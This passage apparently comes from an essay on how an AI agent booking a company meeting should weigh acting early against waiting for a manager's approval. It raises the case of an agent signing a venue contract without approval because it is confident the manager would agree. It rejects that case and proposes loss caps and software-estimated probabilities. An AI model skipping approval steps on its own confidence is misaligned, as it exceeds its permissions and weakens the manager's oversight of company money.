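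A more basic objection is that the agent still needs permission even when the formula favours acting. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the manager will approve the venue contract, but someone else may book the room before the manager answers. The formula could easily favour signing at once. If that were enough to justify signing, the agent could skip any approval step whenever it was confident, and the manager would review only the cases the agent considered doubtful.

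Defenders of the rule reply that it applies only to steps the agent may already take. The agent may consider booking the coaches early because the manager accepted the risk of the fee. It may not sign the contract early, whatever the value of *p*, because signing is the step that awaits approval. The formula helps the agent decide whether to use a permission it already has, so it can only make the agent more cautious.

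This reply works if the permission is clear and the agent doesn't choose the numbers alone. An agent that overestimates *p* will take bad risks with the company's money, so software should estimate *p* from past decisions, and the company should cap the total loss.

The company may also care about more than the average. If the manager refuses and the agent has to rebook the coaches on Thursday at 960 euros, the meeting will cost 21,640 euros with the fee, which is 140 over budget, instead of 40 under without it. A company that can't exceed its budget could sensibly wait even at a 0.9 chance of approval, because it can't afford to risk 180 euros to save 60 it doesn't need.
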